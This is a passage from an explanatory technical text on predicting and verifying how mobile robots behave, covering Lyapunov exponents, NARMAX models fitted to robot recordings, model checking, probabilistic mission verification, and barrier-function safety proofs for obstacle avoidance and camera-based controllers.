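Nobody can start a real robot twice from exactly the same state, so Nehmzow and Walker estimated $\lambda$ from long recordings. An overhead camera logged the position of a Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot, every 250 milliseconds. Position is only part of the robot's state, so the usual method, described in Reina's (2012) review of Nehmzow's later textbook *Robot Behaviour*, combines each position with earlier ones. Two positions a moment apart roughly give the robot's heading and speed. An algorithm then looks for two moments when the robot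 was in nearly the same state and measures how quickly the robot's paths from those moments separate.

The robot ran two programs in a square arena with smooth, light-coloured walls. One program followed the wall. The other, the billiard program, drove around and turned away from obstacles. The billiard program also ran there with an obstruction in the centre, and again with one off centre.

| Program | Arena | Minutes logged | $\lambda$ per second | Time for a 1 cm error to reach 1 m |
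|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | Empty | 54 | about 0.1 | 46 s |
| Billiard ball | Empty | 109 | about 0.3 | 15 s |
| Billiard ball | Central obstruction | 125 | about 0.3 | 15 s |
| Billiard ball | Off-centre obstruction | 136 | about 0.3 | 15 s |

The last column is the prediction horizon, the time $t^*$ at which a forecast of the path fails. Here it is $\ln(100)/\lambda$.

For the wall follower, 46 seconds is too pessimistic for most purposes. The program keeps bringing the robot back to the same distance from the wall, so two copies end up on nearly the same track and differ mainly in how far along it they are. An engineer can safely predict that the robot will be beside a wall in an hour, but not which wall. Nehmzow and Walker expected wall following to have an exponent very close to zero under ideal conditions, such as simulation. The measured value of 0.1 presumably reflects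 the imperfections of a real robot.

### Whether the program matters more than the room

Nehmzow and Walker concluded from these numbers that a robot's behaviour depends far more on its program than on its environment. If true, this would be very useful to engineers, who can choose the program but often can't choose the room. They hoped the finding might eventually let people predict what a robot would do before running it, but said the results needed further consolidation.

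The evidence is much too weak to support the conclusion. The program's apparent influence depends on how much the two programs differ, and these two were about as different as simple programs can be. The three arenas, however, had the same walls and differed by one obstacle. Comparing two slightly different wall followers in a plain room and a hall of mirrors would probably lead to the opposite conclusion. Each exponent also comes from a single recording, with no margin of error given, and the robot was tested only in the laboratory.

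It is also odd that the exponent was the same in all three arenas. If the arena's shape had caused most of the spread between neighbouring paths, the exponent should have been near zero in the empty square and higher with a pillar in it, as in the earlier example of the robot that bounces like a ball. It was already 0.3 in the empty arena, so something else must have caused most of the spread. The cause could be the way the program turned the robot away from walls, which would support Nehmzow and Walker. It could also be noise in the sensors and wheels, which drives neighbouring paths apart too and is hard to separate from chaos in a recording.

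Even a perfectly measured exponent leaves out most of what an engineer wants to know. A robot that steers around a pillar could have the same exponent as one that scrapes it on every pass. An exponent of 0.3 indicates how soon a forecast of the robot's path will fail, but it doesn't provide the forecast. Nehmzow later co-wrote a paper that took a rather different view of the environment. Iglesias, Nehmzow and Billings (2008) wrote in *Model Identification and Model Analysis in Robot Training* that the interaction is "strongly influenced by the environment" and that control code commonly stops working once the environment changes. Both findings could be correct, because a robot can start failing at its task while its exponent stays the same.

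Nehmzow and Walker proposed a good test, which was to run both programs in an arena of a different shape, where they expected exponents of 0.1 and 0.3 again. No published result seems to exist. Other researchers continued to measure chaos in robots. Da Rold (2017), in *Chaotic analysis of embodied and situated agents*, estimated it from the recorded positions of miniature two-wheeled robots that had learned a timing task through simulated evolution. But as Rañó pointed out, positive exponents from robots' recorded paths were experimental findings with no theory behind them.

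*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the exponent to policies that neural networks learn by trial and error. It found that a small change to the state can have a large effect on everything that follows, so even a policy that reliably earns a high reward may still produce unpredictable movement. It proposes penalising a large exponent during training. This supports part of Nehmzow and Walker's claim, that the program affects how predictable a robot is, but it does not show that the room matters less.

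### Fitting equations to recordings

Unlike an exponent, which only summarises behaviour, a model has to reproduce it. The RobotMODIC group built its models by system identification, which means fitting equations to the recorded inputs and outputs of a real system. The procedure in *Robot learning through task identification* (Nehmzow, Iglesias and colleagues, 2006) is to log what the robot senses and does in the target environment, fit an equation, compare the equation's behaviour with the original, and then analyse the equation mathematically.

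The equations are of a type known as NARMAX, short for nonlinear autoregressive moving average with exogenous inputs. Leaving out noise, such a model gives the output $y$ at step $n$ from present and past inputs $u$ and past outputs:

$$y(n) = f\big(u(n), u(n-1), \ldots, u(n-N_u),\ y(n-1), \ldots, y(n-N_y)\big)$$

The output might be the robot's turning speed and the inputs its sensor readings. The function $f$ is usually a polynomial. With two inputs, no past values and a highest power of two, it would be

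$$y = c_0 + c_1u_1 + c_2u_2 + c_3u_1u_2 + c_4u_1^2 + c_5u_2^2$$

The number of possible terms grows quickly. With 11 inputs there are 78, and with 30 inputs there are 496. Most of them contribute next to nothing, so the method has to find the few that matter. Kyriacou, Nehmzow and colleagues (2008), in *Accurate Robot Simulation through System Identification*, describe how this works:

1. Split the recorded data in two, usually in equal halves. The estimation half is for fitting the model and the validation half for checking it.
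2. Rewrite the candidate terms so that they are orthogonal over the data, which means that their contributions don't overlap and one can calculate each separately.
3. Calculate each term's error reduction ratio, the percentage of the total mean squared error that disappears when the term enters the model.
4. Build up the model from the most significant terms and check it against the validation half.
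5. Remove terms whose ratio is below a threshold, usually around 0.05%, and put them back if the error rises.

If $w_i$ is an orthogonal term and $g_i$ its coefficient, the error reduction ratio is

$$\text{ERR}_i = 100\% \times \frac{g_i^2 \sum_n w_i(n)^2}{\sum_n y(n)^2}$$

The result is a formula of a few dozen terms that a person can read, differentiate and copy onto another robot with similar sensors. This is its main advantage over a neural network, which may fit the data just as well but is much harder to analyse.

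Checking the model on the validation half prevents the mistake of fitting the noise in the first half. But both halves usually come from one long session in one room, so a model can pass this check and still be useless in another room.

### A simulator of one arena

Kyriacou and colleagues used the method to build a simulator and ran the most careful test of how well such a model predicts a robot. Their robot, a Magellan Pro called Radix, spent about two hours exploring an arena made of cardboard boxes, 3.9 by 2.4 metres at its widest. The robot logged its laser readings while an overhead camera tracked its position to within about a centimetre.

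They then laid a grid with 10 cm spacing over the floor. For each of its 680 points, they fitted a polynomial that gives the distance the laser would measure in any direction. A more detailed version broke each polynomial into pieces at the corners and edges where the distance changes abruptly. This took 14,280 polynomials, an average of 21 per point. At one grid point, for instance, the distance in metres for directions $\varphi$ between 0.611 and 1.990 radians is

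$$v(\varphi) = 3.772 - 2.336\sin\varphi - 0.051\cos\varphi$$

This gives 2.14 metres in the direction 0.75 radians. To simulate the robot, the computer takes the nearest grid point and calculates the laser readings there. It passes them to the robot's program, which returns wheel speeds. The computer uses these speeds to calculate the next position, then repeats the cycle. The polynomials are therefore a version of $h_r(s,e)$ for a single environment $e$.

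For the test, Kyriacou and colleagues ran a wall-following program that had not been used in the exploration. They compared 15 circuits by the real robot with 15 from each of three simulators. The third simulator used no polynomials and looked up the recorded readings for the nearest grid point. They measured how far each path strayed to the left or right of a reference circuit, another circuit by the real robot. An analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several averages differ, found no significant difference between the real robot and any of the simulators.

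This is a real prediction of what a new program will do in a familiar room, but the statistics are weaker than they look. The analysis compares averages, and a path that swings 40 cm to the left and right has the same average as one that barely strays. Kyriacou and colleagues plotted the distances for two of the four sets of circuits on axes that extend 10 or 15 cm from the reference, and for the other two on axes that extend 40 or 50 cm. So at least one simulator probably strayed much more or much less than the real robot. Failing to find a difference between the simulated and real paths is also not evidence that they are the same. The underlying problem is that nobody has settled how to measure the distance $d$ between predicted and actual behaviour. Reina wrote in 2012 that the precise meaning of "identical behaviour" was still an open problem.

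Judged by eye, the plain lookup table followed the real path more closely than either set of polynomials. Kyriacou and colleagues still preferred the polynomials because they can be analysed and take up less memory. The detailed version takes up 0.9 MB and the simpler one 1.3 MB, compared with 2.1 MB for the table.

Even a known room can change between exploration and testing. Kyriacou and colleagues ran the two on consecutive days because the robot had to recharge in between. They suspected that boxes had shifted slightly or that the battery voltage had changed, and attributed some of the discrepancies to this.

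They write that faithful simulation has to be based on data and "can therefore only model specific experimental scenarios". Some surfaces in almost any room produce extreme readings, for example when a smooth wall reflects the sensor's beam away, and they think a generic simulator can't reproduce this. Collecting the data is also slow. The 680 grid points cover about 6.8 square metres. At the same rate, a robot would need around 290 hours to explore 1,000 square metres of hospital floor, and some of the data would be out of date whenever somebody moved a bed.

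### When somebody moves a box

A fitted equation can still help predict which changes to a room will matter. Iglesias and colleagues steered a robot along a route for an hour and fitted a polynomial that turned its laser and sonar readings into a turning speed. The polynomial then drove the robot along the route without help. Next they added and removed boxes and ladders until the polynomial could no longer keep the robot on the route.

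Instead of adjusting the program by trial and error, they worked out how strongly each sensor affected the steering. For small changes in the inputs $I_i$, the change in the turning speed $\omega$ is about

$$\Delta\omega \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial I_i}\,\Delta I_i$$

A large derivative at some point on the route means that disturbing that sensor there would disrupt the robot's movement. One sonar had high values while the robot was turning right, so a box on the robot's left at that point could disrupt the turn. Another had high values between 75 and 100 seconds into the 130-second lap. An engineer could use this to mark where on the floor nobody should leave a box, which trial and error doesn't usually reveal.

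Iglesias and colleagues also tested one of their sensitivity measures on a case where they knew which sonars the controller used. A neural network had driven a robot along a wall using nine of the robot's 16 sonars. They fitted a polynomial with all 16 as inputs and found five to be relevant, all of them among the nine.

The formula holds only for small changes in the sonar readings, and a new box often causes a large one. It can shorten a reading from several metres to half a metre. Iglesias and colleagues therefore fitted a new polynomial of 100 terms that ignored anything more than two metres away, so that distant changes to the room could not affect the robot. They show the robot driving the route with this version, but give no success rate for rooms with the furniture moved.

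### Putting the program and the room together

A simulator with thousands of polynomials is hard to analyse as a whole. *An Application of Lyapunov Stability Analysis to Improve the Performance of NARMAX* (Akanyeti, Rañó and colleagues, 2009) describes a complete closed loop in five short equations. The robot was 60 cm wide and had to drive through a one-metre opening. The researchers recorded it doing this from 23 starting positions under the control of a hand-written program.

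They first fitted a 49-term polynomial that computed the turning speed from the laser readings, grouped into 11 sectors. The polynomial drove the robot through the opening in all 20 runs that started in the area where they had collected the data. It succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs that started outside that area, and its performance got worse with distance from it.

They then replaced the 11 readings with three quantities calculated from the laser scan. These are the distance $d$ to the middle of the opening, the angle $\alpha$ between the robot's heading and the direction of the opening, and the angle $\beta$ between that direction and a line straight through the opening. This made the controller model, which stands in for the program, very simple. The forward speed $v$ and the turning speed $\omega$ are

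$$v = \frac{d}{40} + \frac{1}{10}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\beta}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{4}$$

A second set of equations, the perception model, gives the next values of $d$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the previous values and speeds:

$$d_k = 0.21 + 1.05\,d_{k-1} - 2.25\,v_{k-1}$$

$$\alpha_k = 1.03\,\alpha_{k-1} + 0.3\,\omega_{k-1}$$

$$\beta_k = 0.96\,\beta_{k-1} - 0.1\,\alpha_{k-1}$$

Together, the two models can predict the whole run from a single laser scan. Given only the starting values and the motor commands, the perception model had an average error of about 8 cm in distance and 5 to 7 degrees in the angles. Akanyeti and colleagues then had the real robot scan the opening once and drive the rest of the way on calculated values. It still got through, typically passing about 5.5 cm from the centre. With live sensor readings, it passed 1.3 to 3.3 cm from the centre, depending on the controller.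 For one robot and one doorway, the two models are very close to the predictive theory $T$.

There is a catch in the equation for distance, though. A robot that drives towards the opening at speed $v$ for 250 milliseconds gets closer by $0.25v$, so one would expect $d_k = d_{k-1} - 0.25\,v_{k-1}$. The fitted equation has 2.25 in place of 0.25. The reason is probably that during the recordings the speed always depended on the distance in the same way, so that $v - d/40 - 1/10$ was always zero. The data therefore could not show whether some multiple of this expression belonged in the equation. Subtracting it twice from the expected equation gives

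$$d_k = 0.2 + 1.05\,d_{k-1} - 2.25\,v_{k-1}$$

which is almost exactly what Akanyeti and colleagues found. The fitted equation is accurate as long as the robot keeps its old program, but it can go badly wrong with a new one.

Akanyeti and colleagues wrote a new program that changed the forward speed to $v = d/10$ to make the robot cross more centrally. With this speed, the distance in the fitted equation settles at 1.2 metres, so the model predicts that the robot will drive forward at 12 cm per second for ever without reaching the opening. The real robot reached it in all 32 runs and typically passed within 1.3 cm of the centre. Changing the program can therefore invalidate a fitted model even when the room stays the same. The simulator by Kyriacou and colleagues avoids this problem because its polynomials depend on where the robot is, not on how its program got it there.

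The number 10 in the new controller came from a stability analysis, using another tool named after the mathematician Lyapunov. The method is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that falls wherever the robot is, so that the robot must settle at its target. Akanyeti and colleagues reported that their quantity always fell if they divided the distance by 10 or more. But by their own formula, the quantity rises when the robot is a metre from the opening, $\alpha$ is 1 radian and $\beta$ is 0.35. The controller may still be stable, but the evidence for it comes from the trials, not the proof.

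Akanyeti and colleagues also made a claim about a whole class of environments. They proposed that the new controller would take the robot through any opening wider than itself, as long as it detected the opening correctly. They tested this on two openings, 70 and 80 cm wide, which left the robot as little as 5 cm on either side, and it passed within about 1.5 cm of the centre of each. But the claim depends on correct detection, and in a new building the robot may well mistake a gap between two cupboards for a door, or miss a glass door.

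### From a theory to a way of writing programs

The group never claimed to have finished the theory. They came closest in the abstract of *Task identification and characterisation in mobile robotics through non-linear modelling*, where they promised to show "how to develop" one. In *Visual Task Identification and Characterization Using Polynomial Models*, Akanyeti, Kyriacou and colleagues taught a robot to follow a moving football and stated that nobody could yet predict robot behaviour from theoretical models. In 2009, Akanyeti and colleagues still listed prediction in untested environments as something they were investigating.

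By then, much of the work had turned to a more practical use of the same equations, which was to replace the robot's control program with a polynomial that imitates a human driver, so that nobody has to write code. Akanyeti, Nehmzow and Billings (2008), in *Robot Training Using System Identification*, reported that robots had learned in this way to follow walls, pass along corridors, go through doors and repeat routes, and that the people training them needed no particular programming skills. In all these tasks, a robot can mostly react to what it senses at the moment. Nehmzow, Akanyeti and Billings (2009), in *Towards modeling complex robot training tasks through system identification*, acknowledged that the earlier models had no memory, which a robot needs when one action depends on another.

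Nehmzow moved to the University of Ulster in 2008. Ulster University describes his project there, "Robot Identification", as aiming to automate the writing of control code and to develop ways of checking it for safety. In *Towards Automated Code Generation for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Kerr, Nehmzow and Billings worked on turning a demonstrated route directly into a program. In *Modelling and Analysis of Agent Behaviour*, Nehmzow proposed using the same measurements and models to study how animals move. How to predict a robot's behaviour in untested environments was still an open question when he died in 2010 (Times Higher Education, *Ulrich Nehmzow, 1961-2010*).

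## Proofs that assume a model of the environment

Engineers who want a proof first write down what they assume about the surroundings, such as how well the floor grips and how fast people walk. They then prove that the robot can never do a particular bad thing as long as those assumptions are true. They don't have to learn about a room by driving a robot around in it, as the RobotMODIC group did, and the proof covers every room where the assumptions are true.

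Proofs of this kind have a common form. Let $X_0$ be the set of states in which the robot may start, $\mathcal{E}$ the environment class that the written model describes, and $F$ the set of forbidden states, such as all those in which the robot is touching a wall. The claim is

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in X_0,\ e \in \mathcal{E} \text{ and } t \ge 0,\quad s_t \notin F$$

The theorems on undecidability don't rule out a proof about how one particular robot behaves in every room of a given class. The proof doesn't cover rooms outside that class, so its value depends on how large the class is and whether anyone can tell that a real room belongs to it.

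### Checking every state

The most direct method is model checking. An engineer describes the robot's program and its surroundings as automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. A computer starts from the permitted initial states and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. If it never reaches a forbidden state, the claim is true of the model. If it reaches one, it can print the steps that led there, which helps the engineer fix the program.

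The trouble is the number of states. If a model has $n$ variables and variable $i$ can take $k_i$ values, the number of possible states is

$$k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots \times k_n$$

Ten variables with 100 values each give $10^{20}$ states, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. This problem is called state explosion. It is worse for robots than for ordinary software, because a robot's surroundings have variables of their own and change at their own rate.

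Lyons and Arkin illustrate this with a three-state controller and a three-state model of the ground. Together they have nine combinations of states, and adding another three-state automaton raises the number to 27. Most of these combinations are of no interest, because the robot and the ground aren't affecting each other in them.

Their remedy is to use port automata, which are finite-state machines that can affect each other only by exchanging messages through named ports. Between two messages, neither machine can influence the other, so one can analyse them separately:

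1. Follow the controller's internal steps until it is ready to send or receive a message.
2. Do the same for the model of the ground.
3. Let them exchange the message, and start again from the states they are now in.

In a small example, a robot wanders by repeatedly choosing a random velocity. The controller has five states and the environment model has six, which makes 30 combinations. Lyons and Arkin had to look at only 17 states, counting the controller's five once and the environment's six twice, before and after the first command.

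Their larger example is a robot with two drive wheels on a surface where the wheels slip. In each short time step, a wheel either grips fully or doesn't drive the robot at all. Let $\delta$ be the distance that a gripping wheel covers in one step and $w$ the distance between the wheels. Let $u_L$ and $u_R$ be 1 for a wheel that grips and 0 for one that slips. The robot then moves forward by $\Delta p$ and turns by $\Delta\theta$:

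$$\Delta p = \frac{\delta\,(u_L + u_R)}{2}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \frac{\delta\,(u_L - u_R)}{w}$$

Suppose a step is 10 cm and the wheels are 40 cm apart. If one wheel slips for a single step, the robot turns about 14 degrees. If this happens at the start of a ten-metre drive, the robot ends up about 2.5 metres to one side of its target.

Because the model allows any sequence of slips, the analysis gives a region that contains every place the robot could reach. Lyons and Arkin plotted this region with a random simulation. They also traced its outer edge directly, which required only the runs where all the slipping happens at the start. They examined 26 of the full model's 160 combined states.

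These counts are encouraging but rough, since Lyons and Arkin concede that their way of counting states may be off by a constant factor. The saving also depends on the controller and the ground exchanging few messages, so it would presumably be smaller for a robot that reacts to many objects many times a second. The model also covers a narrow class of environments, which leaves out wheels that grip only partly, as many do on a damp floor.

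### Programs without surroundings

Roboticists have tried many formal methods since then. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey them in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and argue that testing and simulation alone can't ensure that an autonomous robot is correct, or provide enough evidence to certify it. The case studies they list include a home-care robot, a firefighting scenario and robot football.

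A proof about a robot's software is not necessarily a proof about how the robot will behave. One project in the survey applied the model checker SPIN to a library that passes messages between a humanoid robot's programs. This is useful because a lost message could be dangerous, but no result about the library can show whether the robot will walk into a door.

In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017) review earlier work and find that many papers on verifying robot software include no model of the environment. These papers instead check that the program never crashes or gets stuck waiting for itself. Such a check can't rule out that someone will push the robot into a table, though it might show that the robot never issues a command that would cause a collision.

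Some researchers represent the environment indirectly. For example, they treat a stalled motor as a sign of a collision, although motors stall for other reasons too. Others check the robot's behaviour against its software's record of the environment instead of the actual environment, so a robot that drives into a glass wall passes if its map shows open floor. One group described specific scenarios explicitly, but state explosion limited it to checking whether the obstacle-avoidance program was active, not how the robot moved as a result.

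### Predicted and measured success

Lyons and Arkin went on to develop their approach with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agency was interested in missions such as searching a building for a biological weapon, where a robot may get only one attempt. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2015), in *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions*, avoid listing states altogether. They write the robot's program and its environment as loops that run side by side, merge these into a single loop, and work out a function $f$ that gives the value of every variable after one round from its value before:

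$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$$

Motors and sensors are noisy, so $x_k$ is a probability distribution, which the software stores as a weighted sum of bell curves. The software applies $f$ repeatedly and adds up the probability that the robot reaches its goal within the time limit. O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues describe in *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions* how the software also translates the robot's program automatically, so the user doesn't have to learn the mathematics.

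This method gives a probability that researchers can compare with real trials, rather than a guarantee that something never happens. The trials used a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled robot whose motion errors the researchers had measured beforehand on an indoor floor.

| Mission | Predicted success | Measured success | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a ramp, along a 40 m hallway and into a room | 72% | 70% | 40 |
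| Find a red bucket in a 10 by 12 m room within 60 seconds | 85% | 83% | 106 |
| Follow waypoints using a map, within 415 seconds | 18% | 76% | 50 |

Forty trials are too few to distinguish 72% from 60% or 80%, so the predictions for the ramp and the bucket may be less accurate than they look. It is probably partly luck that the totals for the ramp mission agree to within two percentage points, because the environment model contained no walls, yet most of the real failures happened when the robot got stuck at a corner near the third waypoint. The software did give that waypoint the lowest chance of success, 81%, so it correctly identified the hardest part of the route.

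The waypoint mission comes from the 2017 paper, in which Lyons and colleagues added uncertain obstacles, a second robot and software that locates the robot on a map. The prediction of 18% was so far off because 415 seconds is close to the time the mission normally takes. Around that point, the probability of finishing rises steeply with the time allowed, so a modest error in the predicted duration causes a large error in the predicted success rate. Lyons and colleagues recommend avoiding time and distance limits in this uncertain range.

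Outside the uncertain range, the predictions were much better. In one mission, two robots took turns advancing through a laboratory that contained one to three bins in varying places. Where the software predicted certain success or certain failure, the results of 100 trials agreed to within about one percentage point. An operator can use this method to judge fairly well whether a plan is nearly certain to work, but probably not to choose between two risky plans.

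Small changes to the plan can also reverse the software's prediction. For another waypoint mission, it predicted that a robot relying only on its wheel sensors would always collide with something and fail. After the researchers moved the final waypoints by 15 cm, the software predicted that the robot could succeed.

State explosion also occurs here, in the number of bell curves. When the robot may or may not meet a bin, the software has to follow both possibilities, so the number of curves grows exponentially with the number of steps. The software therefore keeps at most ten and discards those with the least weight. This is reasonable for estimating the overall success rate but worrying for safety, because the discarded curves represent unlikely courses of events, which often include serious accidents.

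### Sets of possible futures

Automata are an awkward way to describe a moving robot, whose position and speed change smoothly. Another family of methods works with the equations of motion directly. Suppose that the state $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g(x, w), \qquad w \in W$$

where $w$ is everything uncertain about the surroundings, such as a person's velocity, and $W$ is the range the engineers assume for it. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state that the robot and its surroundings could be in by then, for any permitted start and any permitted $w$. If the person is walking at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, the reachable set of the person's position is a disc whose radius grows by 1.5 metres every second. The robot is safe for as long as no reachable state is a forbidden one.

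Computers can rarely calculate the exact set for a real robot, so they calculate a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the simpler shape contains no forbidden state, neither does the exact set. If it contains one, the robot may still be safe, but the method can't determine whether it is. One project in the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues used reachable sets to analyse two self-driving cars that meet a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road.

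Reachable sets grow quickly when the motion is chaotic. With the billiard program that Nehmzow and Walker measured, a set of starting positions 1 cm wide would be about a metre wide after 15 seconds. Engineers can instead calculate the reachable set only a few seconds ahead, make sure that the robot can still stop at the end of that time, and then repeat the calculation.

A barrier function makes it unnecessary to calculate the future at all. It is a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. If $h$ can't fall when it reaches zero, whatever the surroundings do within the assumed range, then it can never become negative:

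$$\text{whenever } h(x) = 0,\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } w \in W$$

The proof then only has to cover the boundary of the safe states, and it holds indefinitely instead of for a few seconds. Finding a suitable $h$ is difficult because there is no general recipe, and a poor choice may put most of the room off limits.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

A robot that drives towards a wall has a barrier function that is easy to find. Let $D$ be its distance from the wall, $v$ its speed and $b$ the deceleration its brakes are certain to achieve. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the spare distance is

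$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

While the robot brakes at $b$, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, and $h$ stays constant. If the robot accelerates at $A$ instead, $h$ falls:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{vA}{b} = -\left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)v$$

A real controller makes decisions at intervals. If the longest interval is $\varepsilon$ seconds, a robot that decides to accelerate may go on doing so for that long before it can change its mind. Over this time $h$ falls by $(A/b+1)(\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2)$. The robot may therefore accelerate only if

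$$D > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot which obeys this condition never hits a stationary obstacle. The theorem also covers robots that drive along curves, which the short derivation above doesn't. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the paper defines the distance to the obstacle as the larger of the distances along the two axes of the floor.

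Robots of this kind are hybrid systems, which means that they combine sudden decisions with continuous motion. Mitsch and colleagues describe them in a notation called differential dynamic logic, in which the theorem has the form

$$\phi \rightarrow [\alpha]\,\psi$$

If the condition $\phi$ is true at the start, then the condition $\psi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. $\phi$ requires the robot to start at rest, and $\psi$ requires its distance from every obstacle to be greater than zero. $\alpha$ is a loop in which the robot chooses an action and then moves for up to $\varepsilon$ seconds. The robot may always brake, may stay where it is if it has stopped, and may accelerate along a new curve if the condition on the distance is true.

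The model represents the obstacle in each round as an arbitrary point on the floor. The proof works for any choice of point, so it covers all obstacles at once without listing them. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera, which carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but they supplied the most important ideas themselves, including the quantity $D - v^2/2b$.

The environment class contains every arrangement of stationary obstacles, however cluttered, on any floor where the robot can brake at $b$ or better. The simulator that Kyriacou and colleagues built was valid for a single small arena. The theorem applies to so many more rooms because it predicts much less. It predicts that the robot won't hit anything, but not where it will go.

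### The wet floor again

Suppose that the robot drives at 1 metre per second, accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The formula gives a clearance of about 0.41 metres. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs about 0.71 metres.

The robot's program still contains the old value of $b$, so the robot may accelerate when it is 0.41 metres from a wall. A tenth of a second later it is travelling at 1.1 metres per second, about 0.3 metres from the wall. It brakes as hard as the wet floor allows and hits the wall at nearly 0.8 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this floor, where the robot can't brake at the rate its program assumes.

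Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". They also derive checks that a robot can run while it drives to detect when the model no longer fits.

Engineers could protect the robot by using the wet-floor value everywhere. It would then keep 0.71 metres away from obstacles on dry floors too, and might be unable to pass through gaps that it could safely use. This approach works only if somebody knows how slippery the floor can get. The on-site brake test in MiR's instructions in effect measures $b$, but only for that warehouse on the day of the test.

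### When the obstacle is a person

People move, so the robot also has to allow for the distance that a person could cover before it stops. If people move at up to $V$, the required clearance increases by

$$V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{v + A\varepsilon}{b}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the longest time the robot could take to stop, which is 0.65 seconds on the dry floor. The clearance rises from 0.41 metres to about 1.38 metres for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, and to about 2.36 metres for someone running at 3 metres per second.

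In this case, Mitsch and colleagues prove passive safety, which means that the robot has always stopped by the time anyone touches it. No stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions, since a person can always walk into a stationary robot. But passive safety allows a robot to stop directly in front of someone who has no time to react.

Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave other people or vehicles enough room to stop as well. The proof also assumes a maximum reaction time $\tau$ and a minimum deceleration $b_o$ for whoever is approaching, and it adds $\tau V + V^2/2b_o$ to the clearance. If the walking person reacts within half a second and can slow down at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 2.7 metres of clearance, so it will make little progress on a busy hospital ward.

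A safety proof may require a robot to drive slowly through a doorway, especially if the proof assumes that obstacles can move. Mitsch and colleagues calculate the top speed of a robot that has 25 cm of clearance, makes 20 decisions per second, and accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It may drive at 0.61 metres per second if obstacles are stationary, but only 0.12 metres per second if they can move at 1 metre per second. For one faster but less responsive robot, the permitted speed is zero when obstacles can move at 2 metres per second.

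The same paper illustrates what a machine-checked proof doesn't check. Its list of minimum distances for moving obstacles repeats the numbers for stationary ones. For a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and is otherwise like the one at the doorway, the list gives 0.61 metres, but the formula gives 1.70 metres. This is probably a copying error, because the speeds for doorways and corridors fit the formula in the cases above. The theorem prover checked the formula, not the list. An engineer who relied on the list would leave about a third of the necessary distance.

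Another variant of the theorem covers robots that can't see behind them. The robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see. If somebody approaches from the blind side and touches the moving robot, the contact counts as that person's fault. This rule may suit vehicles in marked lanes, but it is a strange one to apply to a patient in a corridor, who can't know where the robot's sensors point.

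A robot that never moves would satisfy most of these theorems. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that a safe robot can reach a goal, such as a waypoint or the far side of an intersection. For the intersection proof, they have to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because a vehicle that parked there would block the robot forever.

### Proofs for robots that use cameras

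All these proofs assume that the robot measures its distance from an obstacle either exactly or with a known error. One can write an equation for lidar readings, at least in a room with plain opaque walls, because geometry determines the distance along each beam. But a camera image also depends on the material of every visible surface, every lamp and the dirt on the lens, so nobody can write down $h_r(s,e)$, the function that gives the robot's observation from its state and its surroundings, for a camera.

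Requiring the robot to be safe for every possible image doesn't help. There are about $10^{308}$ possible greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. A neural network will almost certainly give a dangerous command for some of them, but this doesn't matter if no camera ever takes such a picture. Tools for verifying neural networks can also show that the output hardly changes when each pixel changes slightly. This doesn't cover the changes that occur in real rooms, where opening a curtain can change thousands of pixels a lot.

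One response is to train another neural network to stand in for the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained a generator $G$ to produce an image from the aircraft's position and heading, together with a few extra numbers $z$ that account for all other variation. They then joined the generator to the controller:

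$$a = \pi\big(G(s, z)\big), \qquad z \in Z$$

This combined network turns a position into a steering command without using a real image. Existing tools can calculate the range of its commands for a whole set of positions, and one can use that range to work out the reachable set. The images had only 128 pixels.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling*, made the method work on a larger system. Reachable sets tend to grow too large because each step adds a little unnecessary margin. Cai and colleagues reduced this by merging several rounds of the control loop into one large network and analysing it as a whole. On the aircraft, the earlier method's final set was 175% larger than theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system whose images contain roughly 3,000 values, 24 times as many as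 the aircraft's. The earlier method could not prove any starting state of this system safe.

This is real progress, but a high-definition colour image has about six million values. A more serious problem is that the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and nobody has shown that these include everything a real camera might record. If the training images contained no puddles, the environment class probably contains none either, and an inspector has no written description of the class in which to check.

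Other researchers leave the images out and assume a limit on the error of whatever the vision system reports. If $\hat{s}$ is the estimated state and $s$ the true one, they assume that

$$\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert \le \Delta(s)$$

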